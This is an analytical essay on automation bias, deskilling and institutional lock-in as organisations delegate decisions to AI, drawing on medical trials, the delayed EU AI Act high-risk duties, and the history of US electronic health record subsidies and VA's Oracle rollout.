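Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead experts, but it doesn't measure how often this happens at work, where AI systems make far fewer errors and patients' health depends on the answers.

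An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Bad advice from people can mislead doctors too. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, doctors did about as badly with wrong advice when told it came from a human expert as when told it came from an AI.

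Training doesn't eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

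*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring *d*. In its experiment, 46 doctors answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors gave up their own answer in 127 of the 219 cases where they disagreed with the AI and either the doctor or the AI was right, which puts *d* at about 58%.

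The doctors gave up a wrong answer for the AI's correct one 64% of the time, but when the AI was wrong, they gave up a correct answer only 35% of the time. That second rate varied greatly with how they judged the AI's citations. Doctors abandoned a correct answer in 2 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the AI's wrong answer, and in 15 of 23 when at least one seemed to support it. These are small numbers, and the doctors' impressions of the citations weren't randomized. Still, *d* seems to vary widely with how an answer looks, and a rule that only requires human approval does very little to limit it.

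The share of AI errors that do harm because a person adopts them can be low. In a trial of AI help for pathologists, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. By the trial's strict definition, adopting the AI's error did harm in 12 of those 120.

Sometimes people defer to AI too little. In a trial with 50 US doctors, Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4, now a very old model, barely changed scores on difficult written cases (76% with it and 74% without). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. More recent results are better for doctors who use AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors working with AI beat doctors with conventional resources but did not clearly beat the AI alone. Such results give institutions a respectable reason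 to remove the human reviewer. If her judgment doesn't measurably improve the average result, her salary is hard to defend, even if she would catch a rare and terrible error.

All of these experiments tested doctors. Judges and benefits officials may behave differently, and they usually get less feedback about their mistakes.

### Whether skills survive

Reviewers can only disagree usefully with an AI if they can still do the work themselves. The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four Polish endoscopy centers that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot polyps during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after (described in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one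 adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

The study was observational, and the patients differed somewhat between the two periods. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for several differences, but Zhou thinks other differences probably distort the comparison. The researchers also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. Detection of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

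Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but that rise almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors. The trial found no significant loss of skill in either group, although some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the final phase.

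The results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked unaided, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, lock-in would be less of a concern, because a hospital could take the work back without retraining everyone. But every doctor in both studies had learned colonoscopy without AI, so neither study tests the harder case of an institution whose new staff never learn to work unaided.

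### Staff cuts at the Agriculture Department

Institutions may also openly give up human approval because they can't afford it. At a conference on October 21, 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called a human in the loop "untenable" in government because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wants AI tools to do the work and report back.

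Rojas proposed other safeguards and called for regulation. Agents would have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and they would run without a person only in an agency that has a good risk management framework, has thoroughly analyzed its networks and isolates sensitive systems behind a buffer zone. The agency would monitor the tools and networks continuously. These safeguards resemble the access limits and live monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to universal human approval.

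Limiting an agent's access and monitoring its connection make sense for network security, which is Rojas's job, but they do much less to prevent wrong decisions about people. An agent with minimal access and a perfectly monitored connection can still refuse a loan to a farmer who qualifies for it.

Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event. He supports keeping humans in the loop and considers AI a real threat to security. He compared deploying it to giving a child a gun, because the adult remains responsible. He is right about responsibility, but making someone responsible doesn't give them time to review the AI's decisions. Niu borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they can't really control, and an overworked approver fits that description.

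### Review that works

The best evidence that people can review AI well comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual reading by two radiologists with a system in which AI marked suspicious areas and chose whether a scan needed one radiologist or two. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and false alarms and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. According to Sánchez, the reading workload fell by 44%.

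The hospitals delegated the choice of which scans got a second reader, but a radiologist still looked at every scan and could check a marked area quickly. The trial also had an independent measure of failure, because missed cancers eventually appear. A benefits office has no such measure if the people it wrongly refuses give up.

An agency could test whether reviewers catch AI errors by planting known errors among the recommendations, much as airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test screeners. It could also have reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that doctors were more susceptible to wrong suggestions when these came early and with little help in interpreting them. Niu would add a log of the documents the AI excluded, mandatory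 pauses before serious decisions and a written counterargument to each recommendation. Sánchez proposes regular audits of unaided skill but says these audits still need testing.

Most of these remedies take staff time, which Rojas says his department lacks. Sampling could make them practical. Suppose an office decides 10,000 claims a month and a proper decision takes 20 minutes. Approving every AI output in two minutes takes 333 hours and may be little more than signing. Having staff decide 300 random claims themselves, without seeing the AI's output, takes 100 hours. If they would disagree with the AI on 5% of claims, the sample will contain about 15 disagreements a month, or 180 a year. Comparing these disagreements with the office's final decisions gives a direct estimate of *d*, though the office would have to allow for the fact that caseworkers also disagree with one another.

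Such an audit can show that a system is going wrong, but it does not help a claimant whose case was not sampled. She needs a right of appeal to someone who will read the whole file and has the time to.

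## Why rules tend to come too early or too late

An office can most easily set up audits and appeals before it installs an AI system, while its staff still know how to do the work. But nobody knows yet which mistakes the audits should look for. The British historian of science David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The social control of technology* (1980). By the time people find out what harm a technology does, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

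People who cite the dilemma often leave out Collingridge's advice, which was that decision-makers should assume they are ignorant and choose options they can correct later. He did not think better forecasts would solve the dilemma. A decision is easy to correct if a mistake comes to light quickly and takes little money or effort to undo. Keeping several alternatives in use also helps. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, connect his work with incrementalism, the view that governments should move in small steps.

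A benefits office that followed this advice would have some caseworkers decide claims unaided, keep a second supplier available and store files that people can read without the software. It would pay for all this every year and might never need it, so these precautions would be easy to cut from the budget.

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. The law professor Gary Marchant and colleagues devoted a 2011 book to it, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Legislatures deadlock, agencies take years to issue rules and courts are slow, so some technologies have outdated rules and others have none.

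Collingridge's dilemma concerns how knowledge of a technology and power over it change with time, while the pacing problem concerns how fast law moves relative to technology. A parliament that knew exactly what to write could still lose five years to committees and elections. Even if it could pass any law overnight, it would have to guess how caseworkers will treat a risk score. Faster lawmaking, perhaps with regulators using AI themselves, would therefore leave the knowledge problem unsolved and might produce bad rules sooner. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only once people deploy it and build it into social and economic life. Slower adoption gives lawmakers more time, but they learn little from it unless some offices go first and somebody studies them.

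An institution can learn a system's accuracy fairly easily early on, because a supplier can run it on old cases. How people will behave around the system is much harder to predict. A caseworker may check every recommendation in the first month and one in ten a year later, especially if her manager has raised her quota. A short pilot can therefore measure accuracy well but give a poor estimate of the deference rate *d*.

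The things that become hard to change later are mostly staffing, skills and records. Caseworkers retire and the office doesn't replace them. New recruits learn to process the software's recommendations and never assess a claim from scratch. The files may end up holding only the fields the software needs, so a person who reopens a case years later can't see what the claimant's doctor wrote. Collingridge counted long lead times and large scale among the causes of inflexibility. Training experienced caseworkers takes years, and a country that has put every office on one system may have to switch them all at once.

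The logistic model can show how much time the two problems together leave for writing a rule. Suppose nobody can tell how staff behave until AI settles 10% of decisions, and lock-in comes at 50%. The time between those points is ln(9)/*k*, which is 4.4 years if *k* is 0.5 and 1.5 years if *k* is 1.5.

### Whether older legal duties are enough

An institution may not need a new rule if an old one already applies. Rules on negligence, due process and professional responsibility apply to people whatever tools they use. *Principles-Based Regulation and Emerging Technology* (Marchant and Carter, 2011) discusses a related approach, in which the law sets general principles and leaves the details open.

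Some general rules have adapted well. EU law has restricted decisions made solely by machines since a 1995 directive. In December 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. This test is close to whether the lender has delegated the decision. In the United States, Houston teachers sued in 2014 over software that rated them with a secret formula. In 2017 a federal judge let their due process claim go to trial because they had no way to check their scores, and the school district settled.

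Neither case required a new law, which is an advantage over AI-specific rules. But the rulings took years, and both depended on someone who knew about the score and could sue. General duties also do little to prevent lock-in. If a hospital stops training doctors to read scans unaided, its patients may get excellent care for a decade. They have no injury to sue over until the AI system fails, and by then the hospital may have nobody who can take over. General duties can make many AI-specific rules unnecessary, but probably not rules that preserve an institution's ability to take decisions back from AI.

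### The EU AI Act from 2021 to 2028

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. The proposal sorted systems by risk, largely according to their intended purpose. It would have required chatbot providers to make clear to users that they were dealing with a machine, but it had no rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, later added a chapter on these models. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but most of its duties were to take effect later, in stages.

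For high-risk systems, these duties include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Overseers must be able to override the system, and its provider must help them stay aware of automation bias. The duties address some of the ways human approval becomes a formality.

They were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them.

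| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for public benefits, policing, border control, courts and emergency patient triage | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| AI in regulated products, including many medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
| Systems for public authorities that were on the market before the duties apply | August 2, 2030 | August 2, 2030 | 9 years 3 months |

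The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

The recitals of the Omnibus justify the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were late, which would have made compliance cost more than expected. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

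In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Laura Caroli disputes the emphasis on standards, noting that they are voluntary because companies can show compliance in other ways. The law does need national bodies to enforce it, and many governments were late in setting them up. Governments therefore helped cause the delay they later approved in the Council.

Business groups mostly welcomed the postponement. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that two telecommunications associations wanted a longer delay, until a year after the standards were in place. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, considered the extension reasonable. The Commission estimated that it would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did no separate impact assessment of the proposal because it regarded the amendments as technical.

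The consumer organization BEUC and Amnesty International objected to weaker protection. The EU's data protection bodies, EDPB and EDPS (2026), worried about postponing core provisions while AI was changing rapidly. AlgorithmWatch argues in *The AI Omnibus* that the Commission should have provided guidance, resources and timely standards instead of reopening the law before its main safeguards applied. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) also criticizes the delay, but for a different reason. She thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the EU postponed the rules without fixing this.

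The case for delay is strongest for a small company that can't tell which technical tests its product must pass. It is weaker for a benefits office that already uses an AI system, because the office can keep logs and assign a competent overseer without waiting for a European standard.

The 16 months matter more the faster delegation spreads. If AI settled 10% of some class of decisions in August 2026, its share in December 2027 would be about 18% if *k* is 0.5 and 45% if *k* is 1.5. In the faster case, the share would nearly reach the assumed point of lock-in before the duties began.

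The delay also lets more systems escape the duties. If a supplier sells even one unit before the duties apply, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives suppliers a reason to leave old designs alone. The law firm Abreu Advogados pointed out that the proposal moved the cut-off for this exemption along with the main date. Public authorities' systems lose the exemption in 2030, but those in private hospitals may keep it indefinitely.

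Medical devices may also be subject to fewer requirements under the Act. The Commission can limit specific requirements where product law gives equivalent protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify the cases in which this applies. According to Niestadt, the Standing Committee of European Doctors has warned that changes to medical device law could make the Act's safeguards inapplicable.

The Act has a further weakness that a later start date won't fix. Before selling a system for a listed use, a provider can conclude that it isn't high-risk because it only performs a narrow or preparatory task. At that point, nobody knows how staff will use it. A tool that drafts decisions may look preparatory until busy officials start signing every draft. The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register such systems publicly, but Parliament and the Council kept a simplified registration,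 which at least lets outsiders find and study them.

EU lawmakers can move quickly. In March 2026 the Council added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, and it began to apply on December 2, less than nine months later. The harm was obvious, and a ban doesn't need an elaborate system of standards and certification. It is harder to regulate a benefits office that quietly delegates decisions to AI, because the harm is less obvious and the rules would need such a system.

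The EU AI Act is one law covering 27 countries and many industries, so it is poor evidence of how quickly a single court or hospital could act. But it is evidence against assuming that a legislature that starts early will finish early. The Commission proposed the Act so early that the draft had no rules for general-purpose models, yet the main duties will take effect more than six years after the proposal.

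### Rules that are easier to correct

Early rules can be as hard to correct as early technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that companies complained the EU is much better at making rules than removing them. Several remedies are meant to make rules easier to revise or faster to apply, but the clearest evidence for them comes from outside AI.

**Sunset clauses** make a law expire unless the legislature renews it, which forces lawmakers to reconsider it when they know more. The US Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act and renewed them more than once. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of these powers to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The 2015 renewal deadline mattered because the public knew about the bulk collection by then, and Congress ended it.

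When a safeguard expires, no rule replaces it, and by then the use of AI may be hard to reverse. It would be safer to put the expiry date on an office's permission to delegate decisions to AI, so that the office must justify continuing. Even then, legislators would hesitate to let the permission lapse if nobody could do the work without AI.

**Regulatory sandboxes** temporarily waive specified rules so that companies can test a product under supervision, as in Utah's program for AI prescribing. They address Collingridge's dilemma by letting people learn about a technology while few depend on it. Britain's financial regulator opened the best-known sandbox in 2016, and economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms admitted to it raised about 15% more capital. That is good evidence that the sandbox helped firms, but it doesn't show that the regulator wrote better rules.

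Sandboxes probably understate how much staff defer to AI, because staff who know a regulator is watching are likely to check the AI's output more carefully. Sandboxes can also open late. The law firm Cooley notes that the Omnibus gave EU countries until August 2027 to open theirs, a year longer than before.

**Threshold rules** are written in advance and triggered when some measurement crosses a set level, so most of the drafting is done before then. Suppose a rule takes effect one year after AI's share of decisions reaches 10%. That is 3.4 years before lock-in at 50% if *k* is 0.5, and about six months before if *k* is 1.5. A five-year drafting process that started at 10% would finish after lock-in in both cases.

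Stock exchanges have rules like this. In March 2020, falling prices triggered a halt in US share trading on four days, without anyone having to draft new rules that month. But exchanges measure prices continuously, whereas hardly any offices measure how many decisions they have delegated. The Commission proposed a trigger for the AI Act's high-risk duties, which would apply six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* warned that businesses would face a shifting deadline. Parliament and the Council both chose fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The proposed trigger also depended on whether companies could comply, so institutions could have become dependent on AI long before it took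 effect.

**Default human authority** would keep a decision with people until somebody shows that delegating it is safe. The rule is in place before the first use, so governance doesn't lag behind. Drug approval works this way and has the strongest record of these remedies. In the early 1960s, the US drug reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide because she found the safety evidence inadequate. Elsewhere, around 10,000 babies were born with severe defects after their mothers took it.

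Waiting for evidence also harms people. AI support caught more cancers in the Swedish breast-screening trial, so a long delay after such a result would leave some women undiagnosed. Leaving decisions to officials by default also does little good if they approve whatever the system recommends. And if an office only has to show that the system is accurate, it could hand over decisions that it can't take back. To delegate benefits claims, an office should also have to show every year that its staff can still decide a random sample of claims without the system.

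## Electronic health records: adoption by subsidy

US hospitals kept most of their records on paper long after banks and airlines had moved to computers. In 2008, 9% of general hospitals had even a basic electronic health record system. By 2014 about three-quarters did, after Congress began paying hospitals to adopt one. A ban on obstructing the exchange of these records did not apply until 2021. The case tests two of the five premises: that friction delays change in medicine, and that rules arrive before lock-in.

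Hospitals had reasons to delay adopting electronic records. An advanced system cost more than $10 million, according to *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014). Much of the benefit went to insurers and public payers, and many hospitals doubted they would gain anything themselves.

The 9% figure uses a strict definition, under which a basic system needed ten functions, including doctors' notes, drug orders and X-ray results. Dranove and colleagues used a looser measure. They counted hospitals that had signed a contract for at least one of two advanced functions, and found that 48% of independent hospitals had done so by 2008. Depending on the measure, adoption could therefore seem to have barely begun or to be about half complete, and counts of AI use in hospitals have the same problem.

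### What Congress paid for

Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act (HITECH) in February 2009 as part of an economic stimulus package. From 2011, hospitals and clinicians could claim payments if they made "meaningful use" of a certified electronic health record system, including one they already had. A hospital normally received its full payment in the first year, then 75%, 50% and 25% of that amount in the next three years. From October 2014, Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, gave smaller rate increases to hospitals that did not meet the meaningful use requirements, and from 2015 it cut payments to clinicians who did not meet them.

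Meaningful use had three stages. According to *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program*, Stage 1 set 15 core objectives for clinicians, mostly about recording and reporting information. Stage 2 required more functions and encouraged clinicians to use the data to improve care. Stage 3 placed more emphasis on exchanging data and giving patients access to it, but hospitals could not choose it until 2017.

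*The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services* reports that 98% of hospitals eventually took part and received $21.8 billion. Only 60% of eligible office-based clinicians did, and they received $16.2 billion. Some critics called the program "check the box" because it rewarded required processes and set no requirements for patients' outcomes.

The government wrote some binding rules for electronic health records before mass adoption, but they did little about how the systems worked in hospitals. It set the first certification standards in 2010, before it paid any subsidies, and approved testing bodies to review each vendor's product. A hospital can still configure a certified product badly. Certification also required tests in real use, but *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* says that the program's evaluations after installation "were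 never effective".

The federal health IT office, ONC, surveyed adoption throughout and published these figures in *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* (2026).

| Year | Hospitals | Office-based doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9% | 17% |
| 2010 | 16% | 28% |
| 2012 | 44% | 40% |
| 2014 | 76% | 51% |
| 2016 | 88% | 77% |
| 2018 | 98% | 82% |
| 2020 | 99% | 82% |
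| 2022 | 99% | 84% |
| 2024 | 99% | 91% |

Adoption figures for the middle years are uncertain. An earlier edition of ONC's *National Trends* gives 97% for hospitals and 74% for doctors in 2014, because that year it switches from counting basic systems to counting certified ones.

The table allows a rough estimate of *k* from real data, though only for adoption, not delegation. Among hospitals, *k* roughly doubled once the payments began, from about 0.33 a year in 2008 to 2010 to about 0.70 in 2010 to 2014. Among doctors' offices, it fell from 0.32 before the payments to 0.27 and then 0.22. Much of the jump to 77% in 2016 probably came from the change of measure.

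### How much of the adoption the subsidy caused

The best-known evaluation, by Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha, compared 4,268 hospitals that could claim the payments with 851 that could not, from 2008 to 2015. Adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and 14.2 points a year afterwards, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). Among ineligible hospitals, it rose by 0.1 points a year before and 3.3 afterwards. If adoption at eligible hospitals would otherwise have sped up as much as it did at the others, the program added about 8 points a year.

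That assumption is doubtful. The ineligible group consisted of rehabilitation, long-term care and psychiatric hospitals (American Hospital Association, 2016), which differ from general hospitals in more than their funding. By 2015 only 15% of psychiatric hospitals had a basic system, and *Exploring association between certified EHRs adoption and patient experience* suggests that narrative notes and worries about confidentiality, as well as cost, may have held them back. Adoption was also following different trends in the two groups before any subsidies were paid.

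Only some of the increase would have come anyway, as hospitals reached the steep part of the S-curve. With *k* at 0.33, growth would peak at *k*/4, or about 8 percentage points a year, but eligible hospitals averaged 14.2. Something raised *k*, probably the subsidy. The study can't separate the effect of the payments from that of the penalties, because hospitals knew from 2009 that both were coming.

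Dranove and colleagues found a smaller effect. They calculated the subsidy each independent hospital could expect and compared adoption between hospitals with more to gain and those with less. By their measure, 77% of the hospitals had an advanced system by 2011. They estimate that without HITECH, 67% would have had one by then, and 77% by 2013. Each additional adoption cost $48 million because so much of the money went to hospitals that already had a system or were about to buy one.

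These results conflict less than they seem. Dranove and colleagues counted signed contracts and stopped in 2011, the first year of payments, while the later study ran to 2015 and used a stricter measure. Both are consistent with a subsidy that brought forward purchases most hospitals would have made eventually. *Perspectives on Challenges and Opportunities for Interoperability* reports that 72% of Ohio providers who were ineligible for the state's payments had electronic records by 2021, although by then they could choose from products developed with money from the subsidized market.

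Taiwan paid no meaningful-use incentives, according to *Importance-Satisfaction Analysis for Primary Care Physicians’ Perspective on EHRs in Taiwan*. Its national health insurance, the only buyer of care, required clinics to submit their claims by computer, so clinics needed software to get paid. The government could then build on that software. Government pressure can also fail, as it did in England. In 2002 the government there launched a national program to install centrally chosen record systems in hospitals, and in 2011, after years of delays, it announced that it would dismantle the program.

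Slow adoption in medicine therefore leaves less time to set rules than it appears to if one large payer can speed it up. Medicare is such a payer in the US, and it could speed up the adoption of AI, as it did with electronic health records, by paying more to hospitals that use it.

### Why record systems are hard to leave

Each vendor stores patient histories in its own structure, so a hospital that changes vendors has to convert millions of entries, and some arrive as documents that the new software can't search properly. The system also produces the billing codes that insurers use to determine payment, so a mistake during the switch can interrupt the hospital's income. Thousands of staff have to relearn routine tasks. The hospital has also written its own order forms, alerts and shortcuts, and few of these transfer to the new system.

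Neighboring hospitals add to the pressure. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*, which draws on KLAS Research data, lists easy exchange of records with regional partners among the reasons hospitals choose Epic. Epic now has 43.7% of US acute care hospitals and 56.9% of their beds. Oracle Health has 21.9% of the hospitals and Meditech has 14.7%, so three companies supply about 80% of the hospitals.

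The best-documented replacement of an electronic health record system is at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which treats more than 9 million people. Harris (2026) described its history to Congress in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. VA has used its own system, VistA, for more than 30 years. Starting in 2001, it tried three times to modernize VistA but abandoned each attempt because of poor planning, high costs and missing features. In 2018 it hired Cerner, which Oracle later bought, to replace VistA with a commercial product. The first hospital switched in October 2020. In April 2023, after complaints from clinicians and veterans, VA halted installations at all but one site.

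VA resumed its rollout in Michigan in April 2026 and had switched 11 sites by early September, Oliverio reports in *VA Said Electronic Health Record Modernization Would Cost $10 Billion*. It plans to finish about 170 sites by 2031, three decades after the first attempt. The ceiling on Oracle's contract has risen from about $10 billion to $27 billion. VA's estimate for the whole program rose from $48 billion in September to $56.5 billion in November, when auditors were still waiting for the records behind the new figure, Oliverio (2026) reports in *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B*. The November estimate is roughly $6,000 for every veteran VA treats.

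Training and change management account for $1.6 billion of the contract increase (Will, 2026, *Oracle breakdown of VA EHRM contract increase released by House panel*). Oracle also kept maintenance work that VA was supposed to take over, so VA is becoming dependent on the new supplier before it has fully left the old system. VA's doctors' and dentists' association wants a pause for independent safety reviews (Graham, 2026, *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system*). But VA called a longer contract "necessary" until every site has switched (Graham, 2026, *VA seeks to extend its Oracle health record contract through 2031*).

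The VA is an extreme case because it is so large and built its own software. Private hospitals change vendors, and Oracle lost a net 56 hospitals in 2025, mostly to Epic. In KLAS's sample of Oracle customers, 35% said either that they might leave or that they "want to leave but can't". KLAS reports the two answers together, so the share that wants to leave but can't could be much smaller than 35%.

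Hospitals are only partly locked in to a particular vendor but almost completely locked in to electronic records, since a hospital that leaves Oracle buys Epic and doesn't go back to paper. Lock-in to the technology itself matters more for AI. A hospital that can switch AI suppliers has some bargaining power over price and quality, but it may still be unable to give the decision back to its staff.

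### When the rules on leaving arrived

Vendors and hospitals can make records harder to move, for example by charging high fees to export them. Congress banned such "information blocking" in the 21st Century Cures Act, but regulators had to write a detailed rule before the ban could apply, and then another for each kind of penalty.

| Step | Date | Years after HITECH | Hospitals with electronic records |
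|---|---|---|---|
| Congress passes the Cures Act | December 2016 | 7.8 | 88% |
| The health department publishes the implementing rule | May 2020 | 11.2 | 99% |
| The ban applies | April 2021 | 12.1 | 99% |
| Vendors can face fines of up to $1 million per violation | September 2023 | 14.5 | 99% |
| Certified products must be able to export all of a hospital's patient data | December 2023 | 14.9 | 99% |
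| Hospitals can lose Medicare money | July 2024 | 15.5 | 99% |

Counting from HITECH understates the governance lag, since a few hospitals had used electronic records for decades. The margin is also clearly negative. Hospital adoption passed 50% around the end of 2012. If lock-in happened then, the ban came more than eight years too late and the first possible fines almost 11. Enforcement may have lagged further still. In September 2025 the health department promised to put more resources into it, which suggests it had not been vigorous.

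The subsidy explains only part of the ban's lateness. If *k* had stayed at 0.33 after 2010, hospitals would have reached 50% two to three years later than they did, in line with Dranove and colleagues' estimate of two years. The ban would still have been more than five years late, so slow rule-making accounts for most of the delay.

The government was also warned early. In December 2010, when only 16% of hospitals had a basic system, President Obama's science advisers urged it to push much harder for a common way of exchanging health data. It could have done so by refusing to pay for products that didn't comply, but it chose to get systems installed first. In mid-2016, ONC announced nearly universal hospital adoption at a meeting where preventing information blocking was still on the agenda (eWeek, 2016).

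An optimist can fairly object that this rule concerned the movement of data, and that doctors still made the medical decisions. Hospitals also benefited from electronic records, and Congress eventually corrected a fault it had allowed to spread. The export rule even makes it somewhat easier to switch vendors, but each vendor can use its own format if it publishes a description, so the new vendor still has to translate the data.

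### AI inside the record system

The main weakness of the comparison with AI is that a record system mostly stores information and sends it to people, so a hospital that buys one doesn't delegate diagnosis to it. Replacing an AI system would likewise involve moving data and retraining staff, but the hospital would also have to find people who could still make the decisions. Electronic records never created that problem on a large scale, so on this point the case probably understates how hard AI would be to remove.

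A system meant to store records can also, in effect, decide whether patients get care. In 2022 VA's inspector general found that the new system at its first hospital had sent more than 11,000 orders for care to a queue that clinicians didn't know existed. The effect on patients was much the same as if someone had refused them the tests and appointments their doctors had ordered, though nobody had decided to do so. At the September 2026 hearing, a member of Congress raised reports that about 300 dermatology patients, some with cancer, had lost their referrals after a switch. VA's chief medical officer did not explain what had happened.

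Record vendors matter even more because they now supply AI through the systems already installed in hospitals. Epic's sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals this way. In a national survey, the share of hospitals using predictive models built into their record system or launched from it rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, according to the health department's technology office, ASTP (2025). Among customers of Epic, the leading vendor, the share was 90%. Hospitals in larger systems were much more likely to use such models than independent ones (86% against 37%), so Epic's lead may partly reflect the size and wealth of its customers.

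Generative AI is also spreading through hospitals' record systems. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals had it in their record system by 2024 and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. ChatGPT had come out less than two years before the survey. After HITECH, hospitals took about three years to go from 12% to 44% adoption of the record systems themselves, even with Congress paying them to adopt. The comparison somewhat overstates AI adoption, because a hospital may have answered yes if only one department was trying a drafting tool, whereas a basic record system had to perform ten functions. Neither survey measures whether hospitals delegate decisions to the software.

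VA's contract with Oracle shows how an agency can add an AI feature without a separate purchase. Oracle's Clinical AI Agent drafts a doctor's notes from the conversation with the patient. According to Will, Oracle let VA try the agent free at several medical centers for several months, and VA then decided to include it in future installations. The agent is part of about $600 million for modernization in the enlarged contract. Oracle has said VA will get later versions at no extra cost.

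None of this was improper, and VA evaluated the product before paying for it. But no rival had the same chance to show its product inside a system that VA had already committed to install nationwide. VA would also find it hard to drop a supplier whose software holds all its records. The agent only drafts notes, which is the lowest level on the scale of delegation. If Oracle adds a feature that recommends treatment, VA may receive it as a routine upgrade.

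The vendors control the records, which may also give them an advantage in building AI. Will (2026) reports in *A ‘signal’ to government contractors* that members of both parties asked at a November 2026 hearing whether Oracle could use veterans' data to train AI. Oracle denied having such access.

Hospitals seem to be adding AI instead of reconsidering their record vendors. The number of hospitals affected by decisions to buy a record system fell by 40% in 2025, and KLAS found that many health systems had moved their spending toward AI and other tools with quicker financial returns. A hospital that switches vendors would also have to replace any tools that depend on the old vendor's data.

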